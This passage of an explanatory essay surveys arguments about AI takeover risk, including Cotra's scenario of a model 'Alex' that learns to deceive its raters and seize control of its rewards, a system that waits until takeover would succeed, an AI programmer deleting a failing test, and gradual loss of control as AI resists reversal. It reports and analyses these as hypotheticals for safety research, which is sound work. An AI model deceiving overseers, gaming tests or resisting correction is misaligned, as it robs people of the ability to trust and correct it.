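Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes how a model could understand what people want without being motivated to do it. A fictional company, Magma, trains a model called Alex on many kinds of difficult task, using people's ratings and other measures of performance. No task has to last ten years. Alex becomes a good general planner and also learns how its training works and what its raters tend to get wrong. Whenever the raters would reward a misleading answer more than an honest one, training pushes Alex towards the misleading answer. Alex therefore learns to look safe and helpful while occasionally deceiving people for a higher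 rating.

Magma then uses many copies of Alex for scientific research, and its staff understand less and less of what the copies are doing. At some point, Alex could get more reward by taking control of the rewards than by pleasing people. Cotra thinks Alex would probably try to take over even if it aimed for something other than reward, since control would help with most aims.

Her account supports the more worrying answer, because it shows how a system could become dangerous without any training on a broad quantity. But her conclusion that a takeover is more likely than not assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training produces models that can advance science by themselves, and that the companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She chose the assumptions about racing and weak precautions as a starting point for discussion,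 not because she believed them. She also set aside Drexler's proposal to divide the research among specialised services.

Both Cotra and Barak and Edelman expect the training objective to shape a system's behaviour closely. *Take Goodhart Seriously* disputes a strong form of this assumption, in which training produces a model that fully satisfies its stated objective. Let L be the loss, a measure of how badly a system does on the objective across all the situations it will meet. Then

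L(trained system) − L(best possible system) = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

The approximation error exists because no real model is large enough to represent the best possible behaviour. The estimation error comes from training on a limited sample of situations, and the optimisation error comes from stopping training before it finds the best parameters. These errors can't be negative, and in practice all three are above zero.

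The lack of examples matters because it increases the estimation error, which is often proportional to one over the square root of the number of examples. By that rule, a system that learned from 1,295 country-decades would have an error 100 times as large as one that learned from 13 million. The fewer the examples, the less the stated goal determines what the system will do in a new situation.

This weakens the reassuring claim that systems trained on short tasks will have only short-term aims and, equally, the claim that a system trained on a proxy will pursue exactly that proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues for caution because nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation would start to do harm, and it calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. Its argument about loss of control also assumes that capable agents tend to protect themselves and gather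 resources whatever their goals are. Without that assumption, the errors might be harmless. An image classifier that gets 1% of its pictures wrong does not satisfy its objective either, but nobody fears that it will take control.

### Failures that nobody can penalise afterwards

Developers hope to use AI for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith compares much of this research to biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of judging results. He expects companies to work hard on any remaining problems with evaluating results, because they will want to automate ordinary science too. He is less hopeful about alignment research that resembles philosophy or long-range forecasting.

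Byrnes replied that people rarely need to judge work in advance, because most bad work becomes obvious eventually. If a company hires a poor head of marketing, its customers stay away. If an AI programmer deletes a test instead of repairing the code, somebody finds that the program doesn't work. The company can then penalise the failure. Byrnes made one exception for designs of things like bridges, where failure is distant and catastrophic, and another for alignment, because nobody can give an AI system a low reward after it takes control.

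This asymmetry matters more for loss of control than for economic growth. A tax policy from the system that wipes out ten years of growth does severe damage, but a later government can change the policy and stop using the system. If the system has made itself impossible to replace, however, nobody will ever be able to use that mistake as a training example.

A long record of good behaviour is only limited evidence about such a case. If a system completes n projects without trying to take control, and every project gave it the same kind of opportunity, statisticians can be 95% confident that the chance of an attempt per project is below about

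3/n

After 3,000 projects, this limit is 0.1%. But a system that would act only when it expected to succeed may have had no real opportunity in any of them, in which case we can't use the calculation to predict what it would do if it had one.

Catching a system in a failed attempt to seize control would provide an example, but perhaps not a useful one. Cotra expects that a company would give the system a large negative reward and continue. The system might learn not to seize control, or it might learn to wait until it was more likely to succeed. The tampering systems Christiano describes could learn either lesson too. Whichever lesson a system learned, people would see fewer warning signs afterwards.

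The problem can arise even if the AI systems that do the research don't deliberately deceive anyone. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, examine a plan in which research agents study whether the next generation of AI is safe. The agents have to estimate the probability that a new system is not pursuing a hidden objective. Much of their work involves tasks that lack clear criteria and on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. Even well-meaning agents could therefore make errors that nobody detects, and produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

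Their estimates should also be calibrated, meaning that of 100 systems they give a 99% chance of being safe, about 99 should turn out to be safe. A weather service can check its forecasts this way every day. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that people cannot measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced system directly, because they can't safely put it in the dangerous situation to see what happens.

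The essay *AI Safety Isn’t So Unique* responds that other fields also struggle to verify the value of their work, although the difficulty may be greater in AI safety. Barak and Edelman note that engineers can test a bridge design's stability before anyone builds it, so the prospect of a distant and catastrophic failure doesn't by itself prevent sound judgement. But engineers learned which loads to test from many earlier bridges, including some that fell down, and nobody has a comparable record of AI systems that could have taken control.

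People may also lose control gradually. In a 2021 episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Christiano compared AI systems to employees who have together become far more powerful than the people they work for. Early on, people could reverse the changes these systems make, but eventually they could not, because AI systems would do almost all the world's work and would oppose the reversal. A ministry that delegates a little more each year could pass that point before its first ten-year result arrived.

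### Where the two sides differ

Both sides can accept that nobody is able to train a system on thousands of decades of national output, but they disagree about four other premises.

| Premise | Side it supports | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A system can pursue a long-term goal well only after training on it | Reassuring | Mostly against it, since skills do carry over to new and longer tasks |
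| People with short-term AI can hold their own against an AI system that plans for the long term | Reassuring | No direct test |
| Training on short tasks can produce aims that reach beyond them | Worrying | Cheating has spread to other tasks, but nobody has shown aims that last for years |
| A system could escape correction before people noticed the danger | Worrying | Arguments and thought experiments |

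The lack of examples offers some protection today because it keeps systems from becoming good at managing an economy through direct practice. That protection shrinks as systems bring more skill from other tasks. The lack of examples also leaves developers with little evidence about which aim a system has learned, and greater skill does not provide that evidence. If skill carries over to ten-year goals more reliably than aims do, the lack of examples will make such systems more dangerous. Barak and Edelman, however, expect skill at long-term planning to be of little use in an unpredictable world, and if they are right, the danger will remain small even when the aims are wrong.
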